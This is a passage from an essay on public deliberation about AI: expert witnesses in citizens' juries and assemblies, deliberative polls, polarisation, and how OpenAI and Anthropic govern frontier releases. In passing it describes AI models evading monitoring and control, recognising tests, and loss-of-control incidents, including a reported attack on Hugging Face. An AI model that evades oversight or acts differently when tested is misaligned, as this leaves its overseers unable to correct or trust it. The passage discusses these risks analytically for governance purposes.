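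Even when organisers plan well, their choice of experts depends on who is available. Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013–14 with 47 members in total. The organisers had to approach 25 people to get seven witnesses. Two-thirds of the candidates declined because of other commitments, and none of the women invited could come. One of the seven witnesses was a member of the oversight board, because nobody else was available. The witnesses received expenses but no fee. Paying them, or letting them testify by video, might have widened the choice, though most of the witnesses thought payment would be inappropriate or unnecessary.

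Forums commonly balance a witness list by position, hearing from people for and against a proposal, or by field, hearing from different specialisms such as machine learning, law and economics. A forum on AI risk needs both. Five machine-learning researchers could disagree completely about the risk of extinction and all know little about law or foreign policy. A lawyer, an economist and a diplomat would cover more fields, but might all have the same opinion of the danger.

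The two assemblies on AI heard from several fields, but there is little sign that either balanced its witnesses by their views on AI's dangers. The Swiss assembly's final report names four speakers: Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, Olga Baranova of the association CH++, and two members of the national parliament. Salathé spoke on both of the first two days and also helped to organise the assembly. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they did not find the talks slanted, though people are much less likely to notice that a subject was left out than that a talk was slanted.

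Speakers in Snohomish included law and technology professors, a city council member who works for the computer company Dell, and the head of Civic Marketplace, a government procurement company. A former prime minister of Norway also spoke because she "happened to be in town". Members did not hear from county staff, the people who would have to follow their recommendations. The county said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That was a reasonable aim, but staff could have given written answers to factual questions about what the tools do. The available accounts of the assembly aren't fully independent. KNKX's reporter addressed the members, and Civic Marketplace supported Barrett and Greene's article, which quotes its chief executive at length.

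Ní Shúilleabháin, who chaired Ireland's assembly, made a particular effort to hear from people the recommendations might affect. She writes that a chair must ensure that experts, moderators and briefing material are not biased towards either side. An expert advisory group helped her design the programme, which covered history and sociology as well as natural science. Farmers might have seen the assembly as a threat, so before the first full weekend she went to the country's largest agricultural show and invited farm groups to speak. All the national farming associations presented their views and answered questions. She had earlier told the Irish Farmers Journal, in *Farmers have a lot of the solutions to biodiversity loss*, that farmers had their own expertise in looking after land.

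An AI forum could do the same with programmers, or with hospital staff who have dealt with a cyberattack. Ní Shúilleabháin also acknowledges how much depends on the chair, who is the "sole judge of proceedings" and has few written rules to follow. At the first meeting with stakeholders, someone accused her of belonging to the elite, and she thinks others involved should keep reviewing what a chair does. Her article is good evidence of what she tried to do, but only an outside evaluation could establish how impartial the result was.

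### Neutral explainers and advocates

Each Scottish jury heard two witnesses for wind farms, two against and one "neutral" witness, whose task was to explain the background as a teacher might. Jurors found him helpful, but some jurors and some of the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral. Another witness complained that there was nobody to cross-examine him. In Oregon, where citizen panels review proposals before a public vote, organisers have also struggled to find neutral witnesses, and advocates have questioned the neutrality of those they found.

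Members know that an advocate wants to persuade them, so they can allow for it. They are less likely to do so with someone the organisers introduce as neutral, so a neutral explainer's mistakes may do more damage than an advocate's. An AI researcher in that role who sincerely believes that talk of extinction is a distraction might leave it out without intending to mislead. A neutral explainer is safest when covering only what both sides accept, with both sides able to make corrections in front of the members. The list of agreed statements that a science court's referee would produce would suit this purpose.

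All seven Scottish witnesses disliked the debate format, mostly because a complex issue has more than two sides. They also tended to consider their own evidence sound and their opponents' misleading. Four doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available. But most witnesses had left after their own session, and the researchers who stayed saw jurors question the evidence and try to work out why the witnesses disagreed. The witnesses could have made this easier, but none sent their slides in advance when the organisers asked for them, and few gave links to their sources.

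In one research project, 97% of the jurors would take part in something similar again, but most of the witnesses probably wouldn't. This should worry anyone planning a forum on AI. Few people know a frontier developer's safeguards from the inside, so a forum can't easily replace those who refuse. The interviews covered only seven witnesses, and the project had no influence on policy, so they can't show how witnesses behave when the stakes are high.

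### How much time each side should get

Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts think a safeguard will work and 10 think it will fail, and that a forum has five hours for testimony. Giving both sides equal time may lead members to conclude that experts are evenly divided. But if the forum divides the time in proportion to numbers, the 10 get half an hour, which may be too short to explain an unfamiliar danger, even if they are right about it.

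Giving a minority view equal time makes sense because the time an argument needs depends on how hard it is to follow, not on how many people believe it. A small group may also have better evidence, as specialists in peat might have had in Cumbria. Equal time also makes it harder for the losing side to claim that nobody listened. But any small group could then demand half the programme, even if its claims have been refuted many times.

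Proportional time protects members from that. It works well when experts reached their views independently, but not when most of them rely on the same paper. It also requires someone to count the experts on each side. On AI risk, that count would depend heavily on whom the organisers included, because Field's safety researchers were far more alarmed than his academics. Experts' views also vary by degree, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be on either side, depending on where the organisers draw the line.

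A forum can also ask every witness beforehand what evidence would change their mind. Members could then spend less time on general arguments and more on whether that evidence exists. For example, a developer's witness might say she would oppose a release if an outside team got round the safeguards within a week. Members could then ask whether any team had tried. If a witness says nothing could change his mind, members still learn something useful about how he reached his opinion.

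This rule has weaknesses too. A witness can name evidence that nobody could obtain, and even an honest witness may have nothing better to offer, because some claims about future AI can't be tested today. Even a good answer may do little to bring the two sides together, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The rule also doesn't set how long anyone should speak.

The best solution is probably to combine the three. Organisers could exclude claims whose supporters refuse to answer published refutations, and give each remaining argument enough time for members to understand it. They could then tell members separately how many experts accept each argument, how they were counted, and what each witness says would change their mind. Members would know when a view is unusual and still hear the reasons for it.

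### Questions and small groups

Scottish witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. The jurors emailed further questions and received written answers before their next meeting. Witnesses therefore had less opportunity to avoid a question than they would in a congressional hearing. Roberts and colleagues recommend that several witnesses answer questions together, so that members can ask why their answers conflict. They also recommend teaching members to assess evidence before the first witness speaks, since a confident speaker can otherwise end the discussion with a phrase like "the science says".

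Organisers can influence how experts are questioned by choosing which of the members' questions reach them. Chwalisz and colleagues include filtering and prioritising these questions in their list of helpful uses of AI. The software would save time, but it could also drop an awkward question because only one person asked it. Publishing the unused questions would let anyone check whether this had happened.

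Jurors may question experts better on subjects they know something about. Drury, Elstub and colleagues found in *Deliberative quality and expertise* that the Scottish jurors connected evidence with local knowledge more often on economics than on the environment or health. Residents know whether a wind farm brought jobs to their town. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an advanced AI system, so members of a forum on that subject would depend more on witnesses correcting one another.

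After the testimony, members usually talk in small groups, where the most confident people can dominate. In Snohomish, the organisers planned for five tables of eight, moved people between them and had members share ideas in pairs first. Swiss members did an exercise on inequality in speaking time. Facilitators can also influence opinions through the examples they choose. Snohomish's members acted out an emergency call in which an AI operator failed to understand that someone was having a heart attack. People answer the county's real emergency calls, and the software only helps them decide what to ask. A second scene, about a real tool that worked well, would have made the exercise fairer.

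### Drafting and voting

Whoever drafts the recommendations can change their meaning, and the voting rule determines which ones are adopted. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, the chair and officials prepared drafts from summaries of the sessions, and members revised them before voting. The assembly agreed 159 recommendations. Swiss members wrote their own proposals and watched the final edits on a large screen. For each issue, they kept only two proposals for society and two for policymakers, sometimes by voting. Their final report gives no vote counts, so politicians can't tell which proposals were unanimous and which barely passed.

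In Snohomish, members voted anonymously by phone, which protected them from pressure, although they could watch the count as it came in. A recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 passed. Among other things, members recommended that the county tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, leave final decisions to people, and create an oversight board that includes independent experts and residents. They also recommended that if an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee check it and offer an appeal.

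A high threshold shows politicians that support is broad, but it favours mild wording. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which both a supporter and an opponent of AI could accept. A proposal that AI should help employees and not replace a whole department or type of job got 23 of 29 votes (79%), one short of the 24 needed. The organisers sensibly also published the recommendations that got between 50% and 80%, under the label "broad support".

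### Everyday uses and catastrophic risk

Neither assembly dealt with catastrophic risk in any depth. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and slightly fewer were that concerned about job losses. Yet the members' five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. None of the 20 proposals concerns extinction or the training of more capable models. The closest are a task force against AI-assisted cybercrime and, in the preamble, a call to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

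The members may have thought about catastrophe and preferred problems that Switzerland could solve, or they may have overlooked it because the speakers hardly mentioned it. Salathé's introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, and open models, and the politicians talked about digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. The proposals are therefore weak evidence that informed citizens consider catastrophic risk unimportant.

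The question put to the Snohomish forum excluded the subject. A county can decide whether its staff may use a chatbot, but it can't control how OpenAI trains one. When forum members asked the oversight board to classify AI systems by risk, they meant the systems the county uses.

One argument among the forum's members resembled the questions about more dangerous AI. A group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Members didn't need technical training to take part in this disagreement about risk tolerance. But an auditor can measure how often a county's software makes mistakes, while a forum on extinction would have to set its limit as experts disagreed about whether the actual risk was anywhere near it.

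## What hearing experts does to people's knowledge and views

Residents of Snohomish County agreed on 35 recommendations after three weekends of talks and discussion, but the recommendations don't show whether the talks improved their judgement. Hearing experts can teach people facts, such as how companies train a model, change their opinions, such as whether to slow AI down, or make their beliefs more accurate, so that their predictions come true more often. These effects are easy to confuse, but they don't always occur together. Someone who learns many true facts from one side's witnesses may end up with less accurate beliefs, and someone who was right at the start may change her mind and become wrong. Most studies measure knowledge or opinions, because researchers can only measure accuracy if they have a right answer to compare with.

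### An evening on extinction at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may interpret human values well because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees could answer the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and 89 people answered it both times.

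Kestin and Soares report the results of a survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

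| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most (by 0.8) among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs rather than become unsure. That seems right, but a persuasive speaker who was wrong could have the same effect.

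The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and their average estimate before it began was already about three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only half the audience completed both surveys. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. The two men on stage also wrote the study. The expert row is based on only two people, who each moved by about one answer category.

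It is also puzzling that people in all the familiarity groups had similar estimates before the talk. If hearing these arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who had already heard a great deal should have been more worried than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect wears off, or the more familiar groups had since heard good counterarguments. Or perhaps newcomers only come to such a talk if they are already unusually worried. A repeat survey six months later would show whether the effect lasts.

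### Forums run with AI companies

Deliberative polls are better designed to measure changes of opinion, especially when the organisers also survey a control group that doesn't take part. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online poll of this kind about AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on it, and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing material.

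Forum participants supported using AI agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. Neither summary gives percentages from before and after the event or mentions a control group, so they are evidence of what participants thought, but not of whether the forum changed their views.

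In the same month, the lab ran a forum with Meta on wearable AI, such as glasses that can record and interpret the wearer's surroundings, and published more detailed results for it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) surveyed 319 Americans before and after they discussed proposals about such devices.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
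| I should control when the glasses process my surroundings | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| The glasses should always be processing, and decide themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |

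Support for letting governments decide rose by 7.3 points, while the share of people with no opinion fell by 7.4 points and opposition fell by only 2.4. Most of the new supporters may previously have had no opinion. On workplaces and schools, opposition fell by 12.1 points, so a fair number of people must have changed their minds. Reporting only the rise in support would hide this difference.

The lab also tested what participants had learned. The share who could identify the correct description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what a "hallucination" is (a false statement that a language model presents as fact) rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. They learned much less about how the technology works. Only 47.2% could say how AI models learn, up from 40.0%, and the share who knew what data language models use rose from 12.0% to 13.4%, which could be due to chance. People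 can probably decide sensibly about recording in schools without knowing this, but participants in a forum on whether a safety test can detect a deceptive model would need to know more about how models work.

A control group also answered both surveys about AI wearables, but the lab's report compares its answers only with those participants gave before the event. Readers therefore can't tell how much participants' answers would have changed without the event. Other Stanford polls on AI also had control groups, including the lab's 2024 forum with Meta, which had nearly 900 participants in five countries and 1,033 people in the control group, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

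Small samples are another difficulty. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions on jobs, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With 52 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so only a very large shift in Colorado could be distinguished from chance.

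Meta's involvement also matters because the company sells AI glasses. In the wearables report, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives was higher after the forums of 2023, 2024 and 2025 than before them in all ten comparisons, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. At Harvard, where the speaker had written a book about extinction, people became more afraid. These results don't contradict each other, since someone can find AI useful and still think it dangerous, but each audience moved in the direction that suited the event's organizers.

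The forums' results may have an innocent explanation, which is that people like a technology more when they learn what it is for. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI in public services. Participants became more supportive once they knew more about specific uses, according to the abstract on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. To test whether the host matters, researchers could give the same material to two random groups and tell one that an AI company was paying and the other that a safety charity was.

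### What jurors notice

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to measuring accuracy, because the researchers write the testimony and know what is wrong with it.

In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied the strength of an expert's credentials and the complexity of his testimony. When the testimony was fairly simple, jurors relied on what he said and his credentials had little effect. When it was highly complex, they found the expert with better credentials more persuasive.

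Relying on credentials is reasonable when you can't follow an argument, and Goldman counts them as evidence. But a witness with an impressive CV may have little incentive to be clear. If a prize-winning engineer explained a safety method in jargon, a jury might trust her because of the prize and never find out that the method had failed some tests. Hearing organisers could guard against this by asking each witness for a one-page plain-language summary and asking the opposing witness to check it for errors.

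Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) studied whether jurors notice a badly designed study. An expert described research that was either sound or had one of three flaws:

- It had no control group.
- It had a confound, meaning that the groups also differed in some other way that could explain the result.
- It allowed experimenter bias, because the researcher's expectations could have influenced the result.

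Jurors were somewhat able to notice the missing control group, but not the other two flaws. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) found a similar pattern in a simulated child abuse case, where people rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but no higher than the studies with the other flaws. Jurors like these might object that the Harvard survey had no control group, but not ask whether it matters that the speaker helped run it.

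Courts rely on the opposing side to point out such flaws, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Lora Levett and Kovera (2008) found signs that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony, without helping them tell sound research from flawed. Such general doubt would be bad for a hearing on AI risk, because it favours whichever side wins when nothing is proved. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera (2015) found that jurors did take a missing control group into account when a lawyer's cross-examination explained the problem. This may have worked better because a specific criticism gives jurors something to check, while a second expert who disagrees mainly gives them a reason to doubt both.

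Legal professionals may not do much better. Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera (2019) gave judges, lawyers and mock jurors psychological evidence of varying quality, and its quality did not influence any group's decisions. Long experience of hearing experts apparently does not replace learning how to assess a study.

These experiments are simpler than real decisions. Mock jurors often read a short summary alone, and their answers have no legal consequences. The experts mostly describe psychology research, a subject about which people already have some intuitions. Non-specialists might notice even fewer flaws in AI evidence, though they might also be less inclined to trust their first impression of it.

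### Group polarisation

Members of juries and citizen forums also talk to one another, which can lead to group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Six people who are slightly worried about AI may all be very worried after discussing it, while six mild sceptics may become convinced that the danger is nonsense. One reason is that most of the arguments raised will support the group's existing view, so each member hears several new reasons for it and few against it. People may also want to share the group's view, or to hold a slightly stronger version of it.

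In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. People from each city met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Unlike groups in a deliberative poll, these groups had no balanced briefing or moderators.

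Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) tested whether such precautions help. They put Finns who agreed with one another about the status of the Swedish language into groups. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, but groups with a moderator and rules did not. This is good evidence that the precautions work, because the groups differed only in how they talked.

Deliberative polls add balanced material and mix people who disagree. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters discussed immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, and his colleagues found that such events can bring people's policy views closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) adds that this applies to complex policy questions rather than to symbolic issues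 tied to people's identity. AI risk still looks more like a complex policy question, but that may change if the two main American parties take opposite sides.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers that divided roughly evenly between increases and decreases in polarisation. It then analyses two of Stanford's polls with Meta, one in 2022 with participants from 32 countries and another in 2023 on generative AI. The organisers had randomly assigned people either to take part in discussions or only to answer the two surveys. Opinions moved closer together in the survey-only groups, even without discussion. Among those who took part, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. Without a control group, organisers could therefore credit a forum with agreement that would have appeared anyway.

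Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people's positions changed relative to one another's. Suppose four people rate their support for a pause in AI development from 0 to 10.

| Member | Before discussion | After, in group A | After, in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Both groups end with the ratings 4, 5, 6 and 7, so a count of opinions would show the same result. In group A three members moved towards the middle, the other stayed at 6 and nobody overtook anyone else, which might be simple conformity. In group B, the member who most supported a pause became one of the least supportive. Kendall's rank correlation captures this difference:

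rank correlation = (pairs in the same order as before − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

All six pairs of members keep their order in group A, so the correlation is 1. In group B, three pairs keep their order and three swap, so the correlation is 0. In the two real polls, the correlation was lower among people who took part than in the control groups on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, so taking part did more than pull everyone towards the average. But people who were confused by the discussion would also change places, so the measure doesn't show that anyone's opinion improved.

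South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors helps separate the effect of experts from the effect of discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how participants answered surveys before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. The committee that ran the poll published the survey results.

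| When | Finish the reactors | Stop building | Undecided | Share for finishing, among people who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57% |
| After presentations and materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59% |
| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59% |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by more than 20 points, mainly because undecided people chose a side, most of them during the final session. The share of supporters among people who had chosen a side hardly changed. Some participants may have switched sides in both directions and cancelled each other out, which these totals can't show. The three-day session also included more questions to experts, so its effects can't be attributed to discussion alone.

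Asking people to reflect on their views before a discussion may not make those views less extreme. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who reflected with the help of an AI system were no more or less extreme or certain after a discussion than a control group. People who did a static version of the exercise rated their understanding of the policy 0.31 points lower than the control group. They may have learned less, or they may have realised how much they didn't know. Self-ratings don't show which, so forums should test knowledge with questions that have right answers, as the Stanford lab did.

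### Persuasion and accuracy

A change of opinion would be good evidence for a claim if true claims were much more persuasive than false ones. Recent research gives reason to doubt that they are. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. An AI system can argue either side of most questions on request. If it could persuade an audience equally well that a safeguard works or that it doesn't, the audience's agreement is not evidence either way.

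Even reasoned discussion doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. Goyal and colleagues examined 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups in a 2021 poll of people at American colleges. When members expressed support for a proposal, their group's opinion tended to move towards it, and more so when they gave better justifications. New information did not strengthen the link in the same way. This is encouraging, but the researchers counted examples and anecdotes as justifications, and a vivid anecdote can support a false claim. The poll also had no control group, so the justifications may not have caused the shift.

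Organisers could use forecasts to measure accuracy directly. They could randomly divide volunteers into people who hear and question experts, people who only read the briefing, and people who do neither. Everyone would give probabilities for the same 20 questions before and after the forum, and organisers would score the answers a year later. The questions could include whether an outside team will publicly report getting round a named developer's safeguards, or whether Australia will pass its law on reporting AI incidents. If the people who heard experts improved more than those who only read the briefing, the testimony was probably worth the extra time and money.

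Suppose the members of a forum give each of 20 events a 50% chance beforehand and an 80% chance afterwards. Their first forecasts score 0.25 on the squared-error measure from earlier, where lower is better. The score for their later forecasts depends on how many of the events happen.

| Events that happen | Score before the forum | Score after the forum | Did they become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
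| 10 | 0.25 | 0.34 | No, less accurate |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No change |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Yes |

In all three cases, the members changed their minds by the same amount and became equally confident, so a survey on the last day would have given the same result.

If ten of the forecasting questions depend on whether there is another big cyberattack by AI agents, one attack could make a poorly informed group look wise. Organisers would therefore need questions on different subjects and, ideally, results from several forums. Even then, good forecasts about next year would be only weak evidence of good judgement about extinction.

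A quicker test would use existing but unpublished results. An evaluator could test whether a safeguard stops a certain type of attack and keep the result sealed. Members would hear the developer and a critic, predict the result, and find out the same afternoon whether they were right. They would also learn which witness had predicted it better. Developers might refuse to cooperate in case the result embarrassed them, so evaluators could start with openly available models, which they can test without a company's permission.

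## Leaving decisions to the companies, and how that compares

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs permission from the company that made it. The company also decides whether to train the model, how long to test it and when to release it. Laws in California and the European Union require frontier developers to publish how they make such decisions, but the developers choose most of the thresholds themselves.

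### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. For most of these dangers, OpenAI defines tiers of capability. A model in the top tier for loss of control outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself, so its thresholds for the most extreme harm are among its least settled.

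A release decision goes through several stages:

1. Staff run automated tests. They decide beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier.
2. The company looks for further evidence, for example by asking experts to attack the model or outside evaluators to run more expensive tests.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards.
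4. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the division of roles between the advisory group, the leadership and the board, and the 2026 document refers to it for details. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a model also has to pass a safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work, and another before its public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, but admitted that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

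Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether any training or release that depends on it can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors.

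The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the danger anyway. This extra check is sensible because every developer can make that argument at the same time. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, though the trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, so the chief executive may decide before they respond.

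Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model everywhere is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than its staff believe. This gives outsiders something specific to criticise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

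### Who may change the rules

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives outsiders a vote on policy changes. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, executives, the Safety Advisory Group and several department heads can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval, and publishes them within 30 days.

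Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. One change in July concerned the threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI's own contribution. Suppose AI would improve threefold a year without AI's help and ninefold with it. The help has doubled the speed, because ninefold progress would otherwise take two years. But if progress was already ninefold a year before AI began to help, and the help only kept it from slowing down, the model has not crossed the threshold under the July wording.

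Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and progress at a steady pace is not accelerating. The reasoning is sound given that aim, but a critic could reply that a company whose progress depends so heavily on AI has already reached a dangerous point. The critic has no formal way to pursue this objection.

### Why companies might decide well

Developers have the best access to the evidence. They can read their agents' logs, question the engineers who trained a model and repeat a test the same afternoon. They can also act faster than any court or legislature. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Developers also employ many of the people who understand the systems. When Anthropic decided in November to improve its safeguards, it moved more than 100 additional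 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A regulator would struggle to hire that many qualified people in a year.

Companies also have reasons to be careful. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A bad reputation can also drive away staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies put pressure on the others. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.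 His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion, but competition for a small number of researchers could well work this way.

### The gap between a company's losses and everyone else's

The main argument against leaving decisions to companies is that most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose that a new model would earn its developer $10 billion, and that a disaster would cost the developer everything it has, $50 billion. If it earns the $10 billion either way, its expected result is:

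gain − (probability of disaster × loss)

This is positive if the probability is below 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If society as a whole would gain $100 billion from the model and lose $10 trillion in the disaster, it should stop once the probability reaches 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%.

| Probability of disaster | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$9.75 billion | +$50 billion |
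| 5% | +$7.5 billion | −$400 billion |
| 25% | −$2.5 billion | −$2.4 trillion |

When the chance of disaster is between 1% and 20%, a developer that cares only about money will go ahead even though society would want it to stop. Lawsuits after a disaster can't prevent this, because the developer would stop at a 1% risk only if it stood to lose $1 trillion, and it has only $50 billion to lose. A rule that applies before the disaster, such as a licence, doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

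The gap also affects smaller decisions. Suppose a delay would reduce the probability from 5% to 4%, which is worth $100 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the developer. If the delay costs the developer $1 billion, the developer won't delay.

This model leaves out a lot. Executives would also die in an extinction, and some of them went into AI because they feared it. Directors may also have a legal duty to consider more than profit. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Directors who follow that rule should stop at society's 1%. However, they depend on executives for information, and some executives own a lot of stock.

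The model also leaves out rivals. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Suppose a rival will release an AI model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster unless Anthropic first takes its customers with a model that has a 3% chance. Releasing the safer model would then reduce the danger, even though 3% is above society's limit. But the rival may believe that its own model is safer. If both companies release their models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 8%.

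Nobody knows the real probability of disaster, and the developer usually makes the estimate. A developer that wants to release an AI system may be tempted to accept the lowest figure it can defend. Treating "society" as a single party is also a simplification, because the patients who would benefit from a new drug may not be the people a disaster would harm. Governments have their own reasons to take risks, such as fear of falling behind China. The economic model also puts a price on disaster, which makes little sense for extinction.

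### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
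- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to pause when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. It thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for, and this is also when a promise would be hardest to keep. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

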